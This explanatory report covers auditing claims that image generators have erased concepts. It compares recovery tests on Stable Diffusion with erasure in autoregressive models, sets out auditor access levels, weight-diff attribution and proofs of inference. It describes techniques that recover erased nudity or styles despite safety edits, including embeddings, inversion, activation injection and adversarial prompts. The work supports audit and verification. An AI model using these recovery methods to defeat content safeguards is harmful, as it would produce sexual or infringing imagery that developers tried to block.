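| Concept | Erasure methods audited | Recovery rate, lowest to highest | Highest rate for random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 5 | 81–100% | 44% |
| Fire hydrant | 6 | 18–100% | 9% |
| Truck | 6 | 34–96% | 8% |
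| Cat | 6 | 10–81% | 6% |
| Nudity | 5 | 48–77% | 6% |
| Seurat | 5 | 55–94% | 14% |
| Van Gogh | 3 | 0–15% | 0% |
| Kirchner | 5 | 0–15% | 0% |
| Monet | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Stormtrooper | 4 | 31–78% | 0% |
| Spider-Man | 5 | 3–55% | 5% |
| ASICS logo | 5 | 0–27% | 3% |
| Pikachu | 6 | 0–25% | 3% |

The tests recovered objects and nudity most reliably. Nudity reappeared in roughly half to three quarters of test images for every method Shi and colleagues could audit, including ESD-u, which does not edit the cross-attention layers. Editing other parts of the network therefore does not guarantee protection against this kind of recovery.

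However, Shi and colleagues ran the audit with two ways of choosing where to inject the signal, and the table reports only the better result for each combination. With the setting that worked less well for these concepts, nudity returned in 8% to 55% of images and Seurat's style in at most 6%. The samples were also small, with the nudity rates based on 17 to 26 images per method, all set on a beach.

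In the Seurat tests, the injection mostly brought back dots, without the rest of what makes a picture look like a Seurat. Seurat painted in small dots of colour, a technique called pointillism, and the detector had to choose between 40 named artists and a few general labels. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting" and rescored two of the five combinations, the recovery rate fell from 94% to 19% in one and from 78% to 22% in the other. The rate for the original model's pictures fell only from 88% to 75% in one and stayed at 89% in the other.

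The recovery rate of zero for Monet, by contrast, may be too low. The largest sample for any one method was 32 images, so even if they were independent, the upper bound on the recovery rate would be about 9%. The detector also recognised Monet's style in only 47% of the original model's pictures. The zero applies only to this audit's sparse signal. When Shi and colleagues injected the whole average difference between the paired prompts instead of 30 selected features, the brushwork of Monet, Van Gogh and Kirchner reappeared.

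Detectors also counted fragments as whole objects, such as cat fur in some pictures that had no cat. The setting that brought bicycles back every time filled the images with bicycle frames, and 99% of them lacked the person who was also specified in the prompt.

Shi and colleagues describe their main results as exploratory because they had looked at some test results before settling the design. They then ran a follow-up with new scenes and a fixed procedure. The audit had recovered cats erased by UCE in 76% of the original test images, but in the new scenes it recovered them in only 7 of 48 (15%). The random control recovered none. In a separate sample, three human raters judged that 10 of 20 pictures showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

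A trial on a newer open model, FLUX.1-schnell, gave even weaker results. An erased dog breed reappeared in 11 of 48 images with the injection and 8 of 48 with the random control, a difference that chance could easily produce.

An audit of Olvane's style may be impossible if the generator was trained on only a few of her paintings, because the audit needs at least 80 cases in which the original model clearly produces her style. It also requires the original model, so a developer who had kept only the edited weights could not run it.

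### Revealing a concept or supplying it

The main objection to these recovery tests is that the tester may put the concept into the model instead of finding it there. A learned embedding comes from pictures of the concept, inverted noise comes from a particular picture, and the signal in SAE-Audit comes from a model that could still draw the concept. If the erased model then produces an image in Olvane's style, the style could have come from the model's weights, the tester's input or both.

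The inputs differ greatly in how much information they can hold. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an embedding for one word contains 768 numbers, while the starting noise for a standard 512-by-512 picture contains 16,384. An embedding is too small to hold a whole painting, but it can direct the model towards a combination of things it learned in training. Inverted noise can preserve the layout and much of the detail of one picture, so generating a picture from it is the weakest evidence that the weights contain that content.

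Pham and colleagues tested the objection to embeddings in two ways. They first compared concepts common in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts probably absent from it. They then trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's data. In both experiments, embeddings worked much worse for the missing concepts. This is good evidence that an embedding usually depends partly on what the weights already encode.

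That result doesn't settle the question for a painter's style. "Much worse" still allows for partial success, and a model that has seen only nine digits has little to combine into a tenth. A generator trained on millions of pictures has far more to combine, as the art-free experiments suggest. In Pham and colleagues' own study, people also rated pictures made with embeddings as closer to the artists' real works than pictures the original model made from the artists' names. The real works used in the search evidently added something that the names alone did not bring out, although the original model may have learned more about the styles than its pictures from the names showed.

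If the embedding alone supplied the recovered concepts, the differences between erasure methods would be harder to explain. Lu and colleagues used the same kind of search on every model, but it recovered far more after UCE than after gradient ascent, even though the model damaged by gradient ascent could still draw about half of the unrelated concepts. The simplest explanation is that UCE had left much more of the erased concepts intact.

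The controls in SAE-Audit address only part of the objection. They show that recovery depended on supplying the right signal and that merely disturbing the model was not enough. With the setting that usually worked better, the audit's recovery rate averaged 40% over all 67 combinations, compared with 2% for random signals of the same strength and 4% for signals taken from another concept. In a separate control, features that the edit had left largely unchanged recovered the concept in 4% of images, compared with 22% for the weakened features under the same setting.

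None of these controls shows that the concept was still in the erased model, because the right signal might itself have supplied the concept. In another check, Shi and colleagues found that the injection could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't ask for it. They accept that the erased model may have built the concept from the injected information, and leave open how much of the concept it had retained.

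In a smaller experiment that comes closer to an answer, they took a model from which UCE had erased cats and passed its activations through the autoencoder without adding any signal for cats. This alone brought cats back in 16% to 34% more images than before, though the autoencoder had learned from the original model and may have restored something itself. The experiment covered only a few combinations, and the same process did not bring back Van Gogh's style after UCE had erased it.

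A better control would be to run the same test on a generator that had never learned the concept. For a learned embedding, the tester can repeat the search on a generator trained without Olvane's paintings. This is much harder for an injected signal, because a separately trained generator arranges its internal features differently, so a direction that represents "Olvane" in one model may represent nothing in the other.

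How much the dispute matters depends on the removal claim. If a developer promised that its generator would never produce a picture in Olvane's style "whatever input it receives", one recovered picture would disprove the promise, even if the tester had supplied most of the style. Hardly any capable generator could meet that standard, because inversion can supply an input that already encodes a nearly complete painting. A claim that the generator has kept no knowledge of her style is fairer to the developer, but a recovered picture contradicts it only if a generator that never learned her style does clearly worse on the same test.

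For sexual content, the source of the recovered concept matters less to the people the claim is meant to protect. A generator that draws bodies well may need little steering to draw them naked, and someone with the weights can supply it whether or not knowledge of explicit images survived the edit. An auditor who recovers nudity with an embedding has therefore found a real risk if the weights leak or customers can supply embeddings, even if the auditor hasn't established what the erasure left behind.

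## Judging whether those findings apply to a closed autoregressive generator

The recovery tests on Stable Diffusion are a good reason to doubt that a generator has lost a concept. But they tested an open model from 2022, and a critic who uses them against a closed generator relies on three premises:

1. When someone erases a concept from an open model, the model usually keeps enough of it for a tester to bring it back.
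2. The developer of the closed generator treated it in a similar way.
3. Customers of the closed service have the same means of bringing the concept back.

If the first two are true, Marit Olvane's style is probably still in the closed generator. The critic needs the third only to argue that customers can make the generator produce it.

The first premise is true of most methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but some edits withstood most of the recovery tests. A critic who doesn't know which method a developer used can only say that the premise is usually true.

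### When the developer did something else

Some developers seem to erase concepts before release. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) names Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 as a recent release that reflects this research. Other developers don't alter the generator, and in those cases the premise about similar treatment is false.

If the developer only added filters and didn't edit the generator, the generator keeps whatever it learned. The critic is right about that, but the tests on erased models are irrelevant to it. OpenAI has already conceded this for artists' styles in GPT-4o's image generation, so recovery rates from Stable Diffusion would only support the point indirectly.

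If the developer filtered the training data, the findings about erased models no longer support the critic's conclusion, because an erased model learned the concept before the edit, while a model trained on filtered data may never have learned it. The critic would have to show that the filter missed some of Olvane's paintings, or that the generator can assemble her style from other material, as the generators trained without art could after seeing a few examples.

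If an API accepts only text and images, customers can't supply a learned embedding, starting noise or a signal for the model's internal activations, so the premise about what customers can do fails at least in part. Even the tests that Weng and colleagues call black-box need more access than such an API gives.

Customers can still try other wording, upload reference pictures, and fine-tune the model if the developer sells that service. A picture-editing feature may also give them indirect access to inversion, which Weng and colleagues describe as widely used in editing tools for diffusion models. If a closed service edits uploads this way, it calculates the starting noise itself, and the customer only has to supply a picture.

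### How an autoregressive generator draws

Even if a developer did erase Olvane's style, the edited generator may work quite differently from Stable Diffusion. Liquid, one of the open autoregressive models that Shakibania and colleagues tested, makes a picture in these steps:

1. The prompt enters the model as a sequence of text tokens.
2. The model gives a score, called a logit, to each of 8,192 codes, which stand for small pieces of a picture.
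3. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws one code at random according to them.
4. It adds that code to the sequence and repeats the process until it has 1,024 codes, enough for a grid of 32 by 32.
5. A decoder turns the grid into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

If $c$ is the prompt and $x_k$ is the image token at position $k$, the probability of a whole picture $x$ with $N$ tokens is

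$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, c)$$

Each factor is the probability of image token $k$ given the prompt and the image tokens before it, $x_{<k}$.

Suppose three orange tokens in a row form one of Olvane's bands. The first has a 0.2 chance of appearing, and each of the next two has a 0.9 chance if the band has already begun. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%. An edit that lowers the first chance to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged cuts this to about 0.8%, so the band almost disappears from ordinary pictures. But if the picture already contains the first token of a band, the model still completes the band 81% of the time.

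Next-scale generators, also called visual autoregressive models, predict a whole grid of tokens at each step instead of a single token. The first grid has one cell, and each later grid adds finer detail. The factorisation is the same, except that each factor is the probability of a complete grid, given the prompt and all the coarser grids.

OpenAI described its 4o generator as autoregressive in March 2025, but that doesn't establish how Images 2.0 or later versions work. The safeguards OpenAI describes for those versions would work with either an autoregressive or a diffusion model. Charging for image output by the token doesn't show that a model is autoregressive, since a token can be just a unit of billing. A product could also combine the two designs, with an autoregressive model planning the picture and a diffusion model rendering it. Google offers both Imagen and Nano Banana, so a disclosure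 about one wouldn't cover the other. For any of these products, a tester should treat "autoregressive" as an assumption until the developer confirms it for the version under test.

### What changes when text and pictures share a model

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EAR* that Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive model built on a language model, doesn't depend on the cross-attention layers that several erasure methods edit in Stable Diffusion. It interprets the prompt in the same network that predicts the picture, rather than in a separate text encoder, so an edit has to change the language model itself.

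When the ESD method was adapted to Janus-Pro and used to erase "nudity", the pictures deteriorated and prompts containing "naked" were unaffected. An edit that works for one word but fails for its synonym is suppression, as seen in diffusion models.

Some autoregressive generators have a separate text encoder. Infinity, an open next-scale model, takes its text from Flan-T5 through cross-attention layers (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *ScaleErasure*). A tester therefore can't infer where an edit could go just from knowing that a generator is autoregressive. OpenAI describes the 4o generator as embedded natively in ChatGPT, which suggests a shared network but leaves open how much the chat model and the generator share.

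If a model draws with the same weights it uses for other tasks, its developer has a reason to edit them lightly. ChatGPT should still be able to discuss Olvane's career and recognise her paintings in a photograph, and a thorough edit to shared weights might damage both abilities. Shakibania and colleagues provide some evidence that an edit can change what a model draws without harming its understanding of images. After they erased objects such as a fish and a parachute from Janus-Pro, its score on a general test of image understanding fell only from 87.8 to between 87.5 and 87.6. However, they don't report whether it could still recognise the erased objects, and Janus-Pro uses a separate encoder for understanding pictures, so a model that shares more between the two tasks might behave differently.

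If the same separation held in a closed product, the chat model could still describe Olvane's flat bands and tall figures after the generator had stopped responding to her name. A rewritten prompt could then include that description even if the user had left it out. A fluent description wouldn't by itself show that the generator could follow it, since a language model can learn about a painter from reviews alone.

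Uploaded pictures may matter more in these models too. In a fully shared model, an upload can become part of the sequence from which the model predicts each new token. The pastiche studies show how easily customers can use uploads on closed services. An edit trained only on text prompts has no training target for inputs that include an Olvane.

### Erasure in models that predict one token at a time

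Fan and colleagues built a method, EAR, to avoid the damage they had seen with ESD. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept and trained Janus-Pro to respond to the first prompt in each pair as the original model responded to the second. Most tokens in a picture have little to do with the erased concept, so EAR adds up the error over a window of neighbouring tokens and ignores windows where the error is small.

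After EAR, classifiers found Van Gogh's style in 8% of the pictures prompted for it and a church in 11% of the pictures prompted for one, down from 100% for both. Nudity was harder to erase. On 1,539 prompts that hinted at nudity, the number of pictures containing it fell from 888 (57.7%) to 382 (24.8%). Image quality also suffered. The FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ from a reference set, rose from 25.4 to 50.4.

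Erasure may not fully explain some of the clean pictures. For many of the nudity prompts, both the original and the edited Janus-Pro returned nearly the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model produces this image when it can't interpret a prompt. A nudity detector would count the image as clean, but it isn't evidence that the model can't draw a naked person.

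Obliviate, the method that Shakibania and colleagues developed, applies ESD's idea to token scores. The original model first draws a picture of the concept. At each position, it then scores the possible next tokens twice, with the concept's name and with no text, using the same unfinished picture both times. If $\ell$ stands for the scores and $\varnothing$ for no text, the target is

$$\ell^{\text{target}}_k = \ell(x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\ell(x_{<k}, c) - \ell(x_{<k}, \varnothing)\big]$$

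Suppose an orange token scores 2 without text and 3 with Olvane's name, while a blue one scores 1 both times. With $\eta = 2$, the orange target is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, and the blue target stays at 1. When her name is in the prompt, these targets reduce orange from about 7.4 times as likely as blue to 0.37 times as likely. Training moves the edited model towards these targets at every position in the picture.

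This partly addresses the worry about half-finished pictures, because the training includes positions where the concept is already visible. But the training prompts always name the concept, so the method sets no target for an unfinished Olvane with a different prompt.

The table gives the share of pictures in which detectors found the concept before and after Obliviate. The Ring-A-Bell prompts come from earlier work on defeating erasure in diffusion models.

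| Concept and prompts | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ordinary risky prompts | 45.8% → 3.7% | 45.9% → 5.0% | 62.1% → 18.1% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell prompts | 91.6% → 3.2% | 82.1% → 11.6% | 55.8% → 1.1% |
| Gore | 87.7% → 39.1% | 86.9% → 56.8% | 94.7% → 77.8% |
| Coca-Cola branding | 94.6% → 5.2% | 98.7% → 4.1% | 87.8% → 0.2% |

Unlike a logo, gore isn't a small, well-defined target. Artists' styles are probably closer to gore in this respect, but the study doesn't give a detection rate for style. For Van Gogh, it reports only the CLIP similarity between each picture and a sentence naming his style, which fell from 24.5 to 20.5 on Liquid and by similar amounts on the other two models. It gives no score for pictures unrelated to Van Gogh, so these figures don't show how many of the edited models' pictures still looked like his.

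How well the erasure worked depended heavily on the wording of the training prompt. Emu3-Gen still produced Coca-Cola branding in 4.1% of pictures when the prompt was just the brand's name and the word "logo", but in 91.2% when the prompt also described the lettering and colours. For nudity, the longer prompt worked better. A developer who says it "erased" Olvane's style without giving the training prompt has therefore left out a detail that could determine whether the edit had any effect.

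Erasing many concepts together was also difficult. After one or two objects were erased from Janus-Pro, detectors found none of them. With three, four and five objects erased, the average detection rate rose to 12.2%, 25.1% and 47.6%. Shakibania and colleagues call these results preliminary. They combined separately trained edits, so training on all the objects at once might work better, but a promise about living artists has to cover thousands of names.

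They also retested EAR, using both the nudity model that Fan and colleagues had released and versions they trained themselves with EAR's code. On ordinary risky prompts, the released model produced nudity in 28.3% of pictures, compared with 62.1% for the unedited Janus-Pro, which is similar to the original result. The versions they trained themselves barely worked, leaving gore at 88.1% and Coca-Cola at 85.6%. Poor settings may explain some of this, because the best window length for EAR varies from 24 tokens for Van Gogh to 100 for nudity.

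### Erasure in next-scale models

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Safety Gap*, found that applying diffusion erasure directly to Infinity ruined its images. Errors accumulate because a small error in a coarse grid affects every finer grid after it. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports the same problem with simple fine-tuning.

During training, the S-VARE method gives the model the coarser grids from a harmless version of the picture, so the model only has to learn a different response to the prompt. The method also leaves alone any token already close to the harmless version. On the smaller, 2-billion-parameter version of Infinity, the results were nearly as clean as the best from work on diffusion models.

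Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SACE*, got much worse results when they applied S-VARE to the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Concept | Infinity-2B, before and after S-VARE | Infinity-8B, before and after S-VARE |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 53.0% → 3.0% | 97.7% → 80.9% |
| Van Gogh's style | 76.0% → 8.2% | 64% → 46% |
| Church | 94.2% → 4.4% | 97.0% → 88.0% |

This isn't a straightforward failure to replicate. Yang and colleagues didn't have the original code for S-VARE, so they wrote their own version, which they compared with a method of their own. They also used people to judge nudity, whereas Zhong and colleagues used a detector. But if changing the model's size and rewriting the code can move a rate from 3% to 81%, a suppression rate measured on an open model is a poor guide to the rate on a closed one, even when both developers use a method with the same name.

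Yang and colleagues propose editing only Infinity's response at the first, one-cell grid. They argue that the model fixes the concept there "irrevocably", because it gives almost no new attention to the concept's name in later grids. Their edit reduced nudity from 97.7% to 17.5% and Van Gogh's style from 64% to 8%, but it reduced churches only from 97% to 65%.

The results of Wang and colleagues are hard to reconcile with that argument. Their method doesn't change the first two grids and steers the scores only in the third to eighth. On 931 sexual prompts, a detector found 182 exposed body parts with the method, down from 1,042 without it. Steering the later grids couldn't have had that effect if the first grid had permanently fixed the concept. They used the smaller Infinity, so the larger one might differ. The disagreement matters for erasure because an edit aimed at the first grid may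 leave later ones able to supply the concept, especially if a user's upload determines the coarse layout.

ScaleErasure, the method in that study, works at run time and doesn't change the weights. It shows how a closed autoregressive service could steer its pictures without refusing a request. It added only 9% to the time per picture, from 2.33 to 2.54 seconds, which an outsider would struggle to notice.

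All the detection rates for artists' styles in these studies are for Van Gogh, who is world-famous, whereas Olvane is an obscure living artist.

### Recovery tests without a counterpart

*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* defines erasure as ensuring that a model "can no longer synthesize images corresponding to that concept". The tests of the five erasure methods described above are much weaker than that definition requires. The developers used fixed lists of text prompts and didn't report trying to bring a concept back with a learned embedding, an uploaded picture, fine-tuning or injected activations.

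| Test on diffusion models | Nearest test on an autoregressive model | Run in these five studies? | Available to customers with text and image inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request by name | The same | Yes | Yes |
| Search for other wording | The same | Only with ready-made prompts | Yes, if the account survives |
| Learned embedding | Search for an input embedding | No | No |
| Noise from an inverted picture | No exact equivalent | No | No |
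| Original model runs the first steps | Original model draws the first tokens | No | No |
| Fill in a masked picture | The same | No | If the service offers editing |
| Fine-tuning | The same | No | If the developer sells it |
| Injected activations | The same, with newly trained autoencoders | No | No |

The ready-made prompts are a weak substitute for searching for prompts that defeat the edited model. Zhong and colleagues borrowed theirs from diffusion research because no such collection existed for next-scale models. These prompts work on unedited autoregressive models, as the 91.6% for Liquid shows, but nobody adapted them to the edited ones. On Janus-Pro after Obliviate, the Ring-A-Bell prompts, which are meant to be adversarial, produced nudity in 1.1% of pictures, while ordinary risky prompts did so in 18.1%. Reporting only the first figure would present the easier test as the harder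 one. The percentages are also consistent with a set of 95 prompts, in which case the 1.1% would be a single picture, with an upper bound of about 4.9% on the true rate. Shakibania and colleagues leave searches that adapt to the edited model to future work.

Inversion has no exact equivalent in an autoregressive model because the model doesn't start from a grid of noise. A tester could force the model to output the tokens of a real Olvane painting one by one, but the decoder would then reproduce it regardless of what the model had learned.

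The factorisation offers a better test, which none of these studies used. Someone with the weights can feed in the tokens of a real Olvane painting and read the probability the model assigns to each, with and without her name in the prompt. If her name makes each of 1,024 tokens just 10% more likely on average, the whole painting becomes $1.1^{1024}$, or about $10^{42}$, times as likely. The test could therefore detect a link too weak to see in finished pictures. It would need a comparison with a model not trained on her work, and it would miss any brushwork that the tokens don't capture.

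### How far to lower confidence

The reason to apply the diffusion evidence is that the edits are similar. Obliviate uses ESD's target with token scores in place of noise estimates, and EAR also trains on prompts that name the concept. Such edits don't guarantee anything about inputs left out of training, and the autoregressive results already show signs of this, such as the edit that missed "naked" and the Coca-Cola edit that depended on its wording. Shared weights may also preserve a good description of the style, which ordinary customers can supply with reference pictures.

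However, none of these studies has shown that an erased concept comes back in an autoregressive model under the tests that recovered erased concepts from Stable Diffusion. Where concepts remained, the edit had usually failed on ordinary requests, which an outsider could notice. Some diffusion edits resisted recovery well, and a company with far more computing power than a university might combine several methods, or erase a style and retrain without it. The open models are also much weaker than current products, and Janus-Pro, for example, makes pictures only 384 pixels wide.

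The diffusion evidence should make a clean test result less convincing, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a tester starts with a 50% belief that a developer removed Olvane's style, then sends a batch of requests naming her and gets no imitation. If the style is gone, this result is certain. Without knowing about the recovery tests, the tester might assume that a merely suppressed style would give the same result half the time, which would raise the belief to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. The Stable Diffusion tests suggest that suppression can hide a concept from named requests very well. If a suppressed style would give a clean result 90% of the time, the belief rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or 53%.

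These inputs are invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them. The diffusion evidence removes most of the reassurance that seemed to come from a test in which requests naming the artist never produced the style. It doesn't prove that the style is still in the model, and a critic who cites a 71% or 90% recovery rate from Stable Diffusion as an estimate for a closed autoregressive generator is claiming far too much.

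The tester should give more weight to the developer's account of what it did than to the generator's architecture. If the developer says it fine-tuned a finished generator to ignore Olvane's name, and offers only tests with text prompts, the tester should consider suppression more likely than removal, whether or not the generator is autoregressive. If the developer says it trained the generator from scratch without her paintings, the recovery tests on erased models are barely relevant to the claim, and the tester should ask about the training data instead.

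## Choosing the access that would settle the claim

Marit Olvane can use an ordinary account to test a developer's claim that its service refuses requests for her style. An ordinary account might also be enough to disprove a claim that the generator itself can no longer produce her style. Good evidence for that claim requires more access, but not necessarily to everything the developer has. If an auditor demands all the weights and training images just to check whether the service refuses requests, the developer has a good reason to say no.

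### Seven steps from an account to the training data

Testing through an ordinary API account can disprove more than it can confirm. One authentic picture in Olvane's style is enough to disprove the claim that the service never returns such pictures, or that the generator can't make them. If no such picture appears, testers can't tell whether a filter blocked it or the generator couldn't make it. The developer risks little beyond bad publicity, because it already sells this access.

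The next level of access is the same API with logs of the auditor's own requests. The logs would show the prompt that the generator received, whether the generator ran, and any picture that a classifier discarded. Suppose the auditor sends 100 requests and gets 60 refusals and 40 pictures of ordinary harbours. If the logs show that the chat model blocked the 60 and removed Olvane's name from the other 40, the test provides no evidence of how the generator responds to her name. The auditor has to trust the developer's logs, and the developer risks revealing which wording gets past each layer.

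With the filters off, the auditor's prompt goes straight to the generator, and the auditor sees every picture it produces. If Olvane's harbours appear at once, only the filters were blocking them. If they don't, the auditor has a bound for the generator alone, but only for text requests, and many erased versions of Stable Diffusion also appeared unable to produce the erased content when testers asked for it by name. Anyone who stole a password could use the product without safeguards, so the developer would want to limit the accounts and the number of requests.

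Fine-tuning and learned embeddings test whether the generator can easily be made to produce the style again. The auditor supplies paintings, and the developer runs the training or the search on its own servers, so the auditor never receives the weights. If the generator then produces the style, it may have learned it from those paintings, so the auditor also needs a comparison with a style the generator never learned. The developer's risk depends on which values it sends back to the auditor. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal values, such as products of weights and activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

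Under supervised white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the real generator, either in a secure room at the developer's offices or through a remote interface that prevents copying. For an autoregressive generator, the auditor could measure whether Olvane's name makes the tokens of her real paintings more probable. A negative result covers only the tests the auditor ran. The developer risks exposing how it built the generator.

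Comparing the weights from before and after an edit shows what the edit changed, and some white-box tests, such as SAE-Audit by Shi and colleagues, need both versions. Leaking the earlier version would be more dangerous, because it can still produce everything the developer tried to remove.

An auditor could also search the training data without having access to the generator. Finding one of Olvane's paintings there would refute a claim that the developer left them all out. Finding none would support the claim only if records show that the developer trained this generator on that collection and no other, and even then the search could miss a cropped or uncaptioned copy. Searches can also find material that developers didn't know about. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found overlooked child-abuse material in widely used training datasets. By allowing a search, the developer also risks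 exposing private pictures, its suppliers and evidence for a copyright lawsuit.

| Claim | Least access that could refute it | Least access that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 listed requests return the style | Ordinary API | Ordinary API, with enough requests |
| The service never returns the style | Ordinary API | None |
| The output filter catches most sexual images | API with logs | API with logs, for the requests tested |
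| The generator rarely draws the style when asked by name | Ordinary API, if many such requests return it; otherwise filters off | Filters off, with enough requests |
| The generator has kept no knowledge of the style | Ordinary API, if her name alone brings the style back; otherwise embeddings or fine-tuning, with a comparison | None; supervised white-box tests give the best evidence |
| The developer edited the generator to remove the style | Weights from before and after | Weights from before and after |
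| The developer left her paintings out of training | Searchable training data | Searchable training data, with records linking it to the generator |

### Comparing the weights from before and after

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TRACER, a method that identifies the concepts an edit erased. It needs only the original weights, the edited weights and a list of candidate words, and it runs in seconds without generating an image.

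TRACER starts by subtracting each original weight matrix $W$ from its edited version $W'$, which leaves the change $\Delta W$. If $x$ is the encoding of a word, $\Delta W x$ is the difference that the edit made to the matrix's response to that word. The squared size of this difference is

$$\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2 = x^\top (\Delta W^\top \Delta W)\,x$$

An edit aimed at Olvane should give a large value for her name and a small one for "bicycle". TRACER adds up the matrices $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$ from layers that receive the same kind of input, after adjusting their strengths so that heavily edited layers don't hide the others. The total, $G$, is the edit's footprint. TRACER also reduces the parts of the encodings that many words have in common, which would otherwise give unrelated words high scores. The share of the footprint that a set of words $S$ accounts for is

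$$\phi(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S\, G\, P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)}$$

where $P_S$ keeps only the directions that the words' encodings span, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose encodings had just two numbers, with "Olvane" at (1, 0) and "harbour" at (0.6, 0.8), and the footprint lay entirely along the first number. "Olvane" would account for 100% of it and "harbour" for 36%, so an auditor who scored each word separately might think the developer had targeted both. TRACER chooses "Olvane" first and then counts only what each remaining word adds, so "harbour" scores zero. It repeats this step and estimates the number of erased concepts from the point where the best remaining candidate no longer stands out.

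Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on objects and artists' styles erased from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. They counted a result as correct only if it named every erased concept and no others. Accuracy was 100% in nearly every setting and never fell below 94% for objects or 92% for styles. Comparing pictures from the two versions worked much worse. When ESD erased five objects, that comparison found 16% of them, while TRACER found them all.

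For Olvane, a match would be good evidence that the developer's edit targeted her name, but it would not show that her style was gone, because a concept can be recoverable even when its erasure is detectable. TRACER identified every set of objects that the UCE method had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.5. In version 1.4, Weng and colleagues used learned embeddings to bring back UCE-erased objects in about 90% of images.

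The result may not carry over to a commercial generator. Deng and colleagues worked with open models and published erasure methods, and they did not train the models further after editing them. A developer who did would add changes unrelated to the removal. Deng and colleagues report no identification results for explicit content, and they left out faces because the erasure methods damaged too much else. A filter or run-time steering leaves no footprint. The auditor also has to add Olvane's name to the list, since TRACER can only identify names on it.

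Deng and colleagues present TRACER as an attack because a developer may have good reasons to keep its removal list secret. The list might name people who asked for protection, and someone who learned their names would know which content to try to recover. An auditor acting for Olvane doesn't need the other names on the list, so the developer could run the comparison under supervision and report only how her name ranks among painters both sides chose beforehand.

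### Proving that customers get the audited generator

A developer could show the auditor an edited generator while serving customers the original. This could happen without intent to deceive, for example if engineers restored an older version after a fault. A test on a special endpoint or a private copy therefore needs evidence that the public service uses the same generator.

The developer can begin with a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it publishes once. If anyone changed a weight, the fingerprint would no longer match. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of how a developer trained a language model, reports that a commitment suitable for such proofs takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for its largest model, which has 13 billion. But a published fingerprint doesn't prove that the service uses those weights, so the developer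 also has to prove that each response came from them.

Secure hardware is one way to do that. The chip measures the software and weights it loads and signs the result with a built-in key, so a customer can compare that result with the fingerprint. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the customer must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware instead, and that the method works only on certain processors. He also points out that a receipt signed by the developer is just a statement from the party under suspicion.

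A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer proves mathematically that the committed weights produced a given output, without revealing the weights. These proofs now work for large language models, though producing one takes much more computation than running the model.

| System | Language model | What the developer proves | Reported cost | Keeps the weights secret? |
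|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) | One complete inference | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 6.4 cents | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion, with 16.15 billion used per token) | Windows of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per window on one GPU, in batches of 24 | Yes |
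| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion) | Random spot checks of one response | 450 seconds of GPU time | That is the aim, but part of the security proof is unfinished |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a faster scheme. The developer commits to the internal values of a run in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals a small part of them for checking. The check also discloses some of the weights, which the developer of a closed generator may not accept.

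*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg intends Sable for open models, because repeated proofs would leak closed weights after about 20,000 uses. The developer also has to serve an integer version of the model, whose most likely next token matches the ordinary version's at only 86.3% of positions, so an auditor would have to run the recovery tests on the integer version too. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

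His own system, FlashProve-Next, checks random pieces of the normal computation. With its default settings, a developer could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. That is strict enough to catch a switch to a much smaller model, but it might miss a developer who restored the original weights in a few edited layers. Lowering the share that can be wrong to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

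No published work appears to have proved a complete run of an image generator. *ZK-WAGON* (Ramakrishnan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) came closest, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a small generator called TinyGAN, but it proved only selected layers to save computation. For Stable Diffusion, those layers came from the autoencoder, which converts between pictures and latents, so the proof didn't cover the noise-removing network that most erasure methods edit. The paper gives no proving times. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, the toolkit *ZK-WAGON* used, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine when a small language model's internal encodings were longer than 512 numbers.

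An autoregressive generator may be easier to cover, because a 1,024-token picture fills one FlashProve window. But Solberg notes that FlashProve checks only one token per window by default and doesn't check random sampling, which image generators such as Liquid use to choose each token. The developer would also have to prove the computation of the decoder that turns tokens into pixels. Diffusion models look harder to cover, since they run the whole network many times for each picture.

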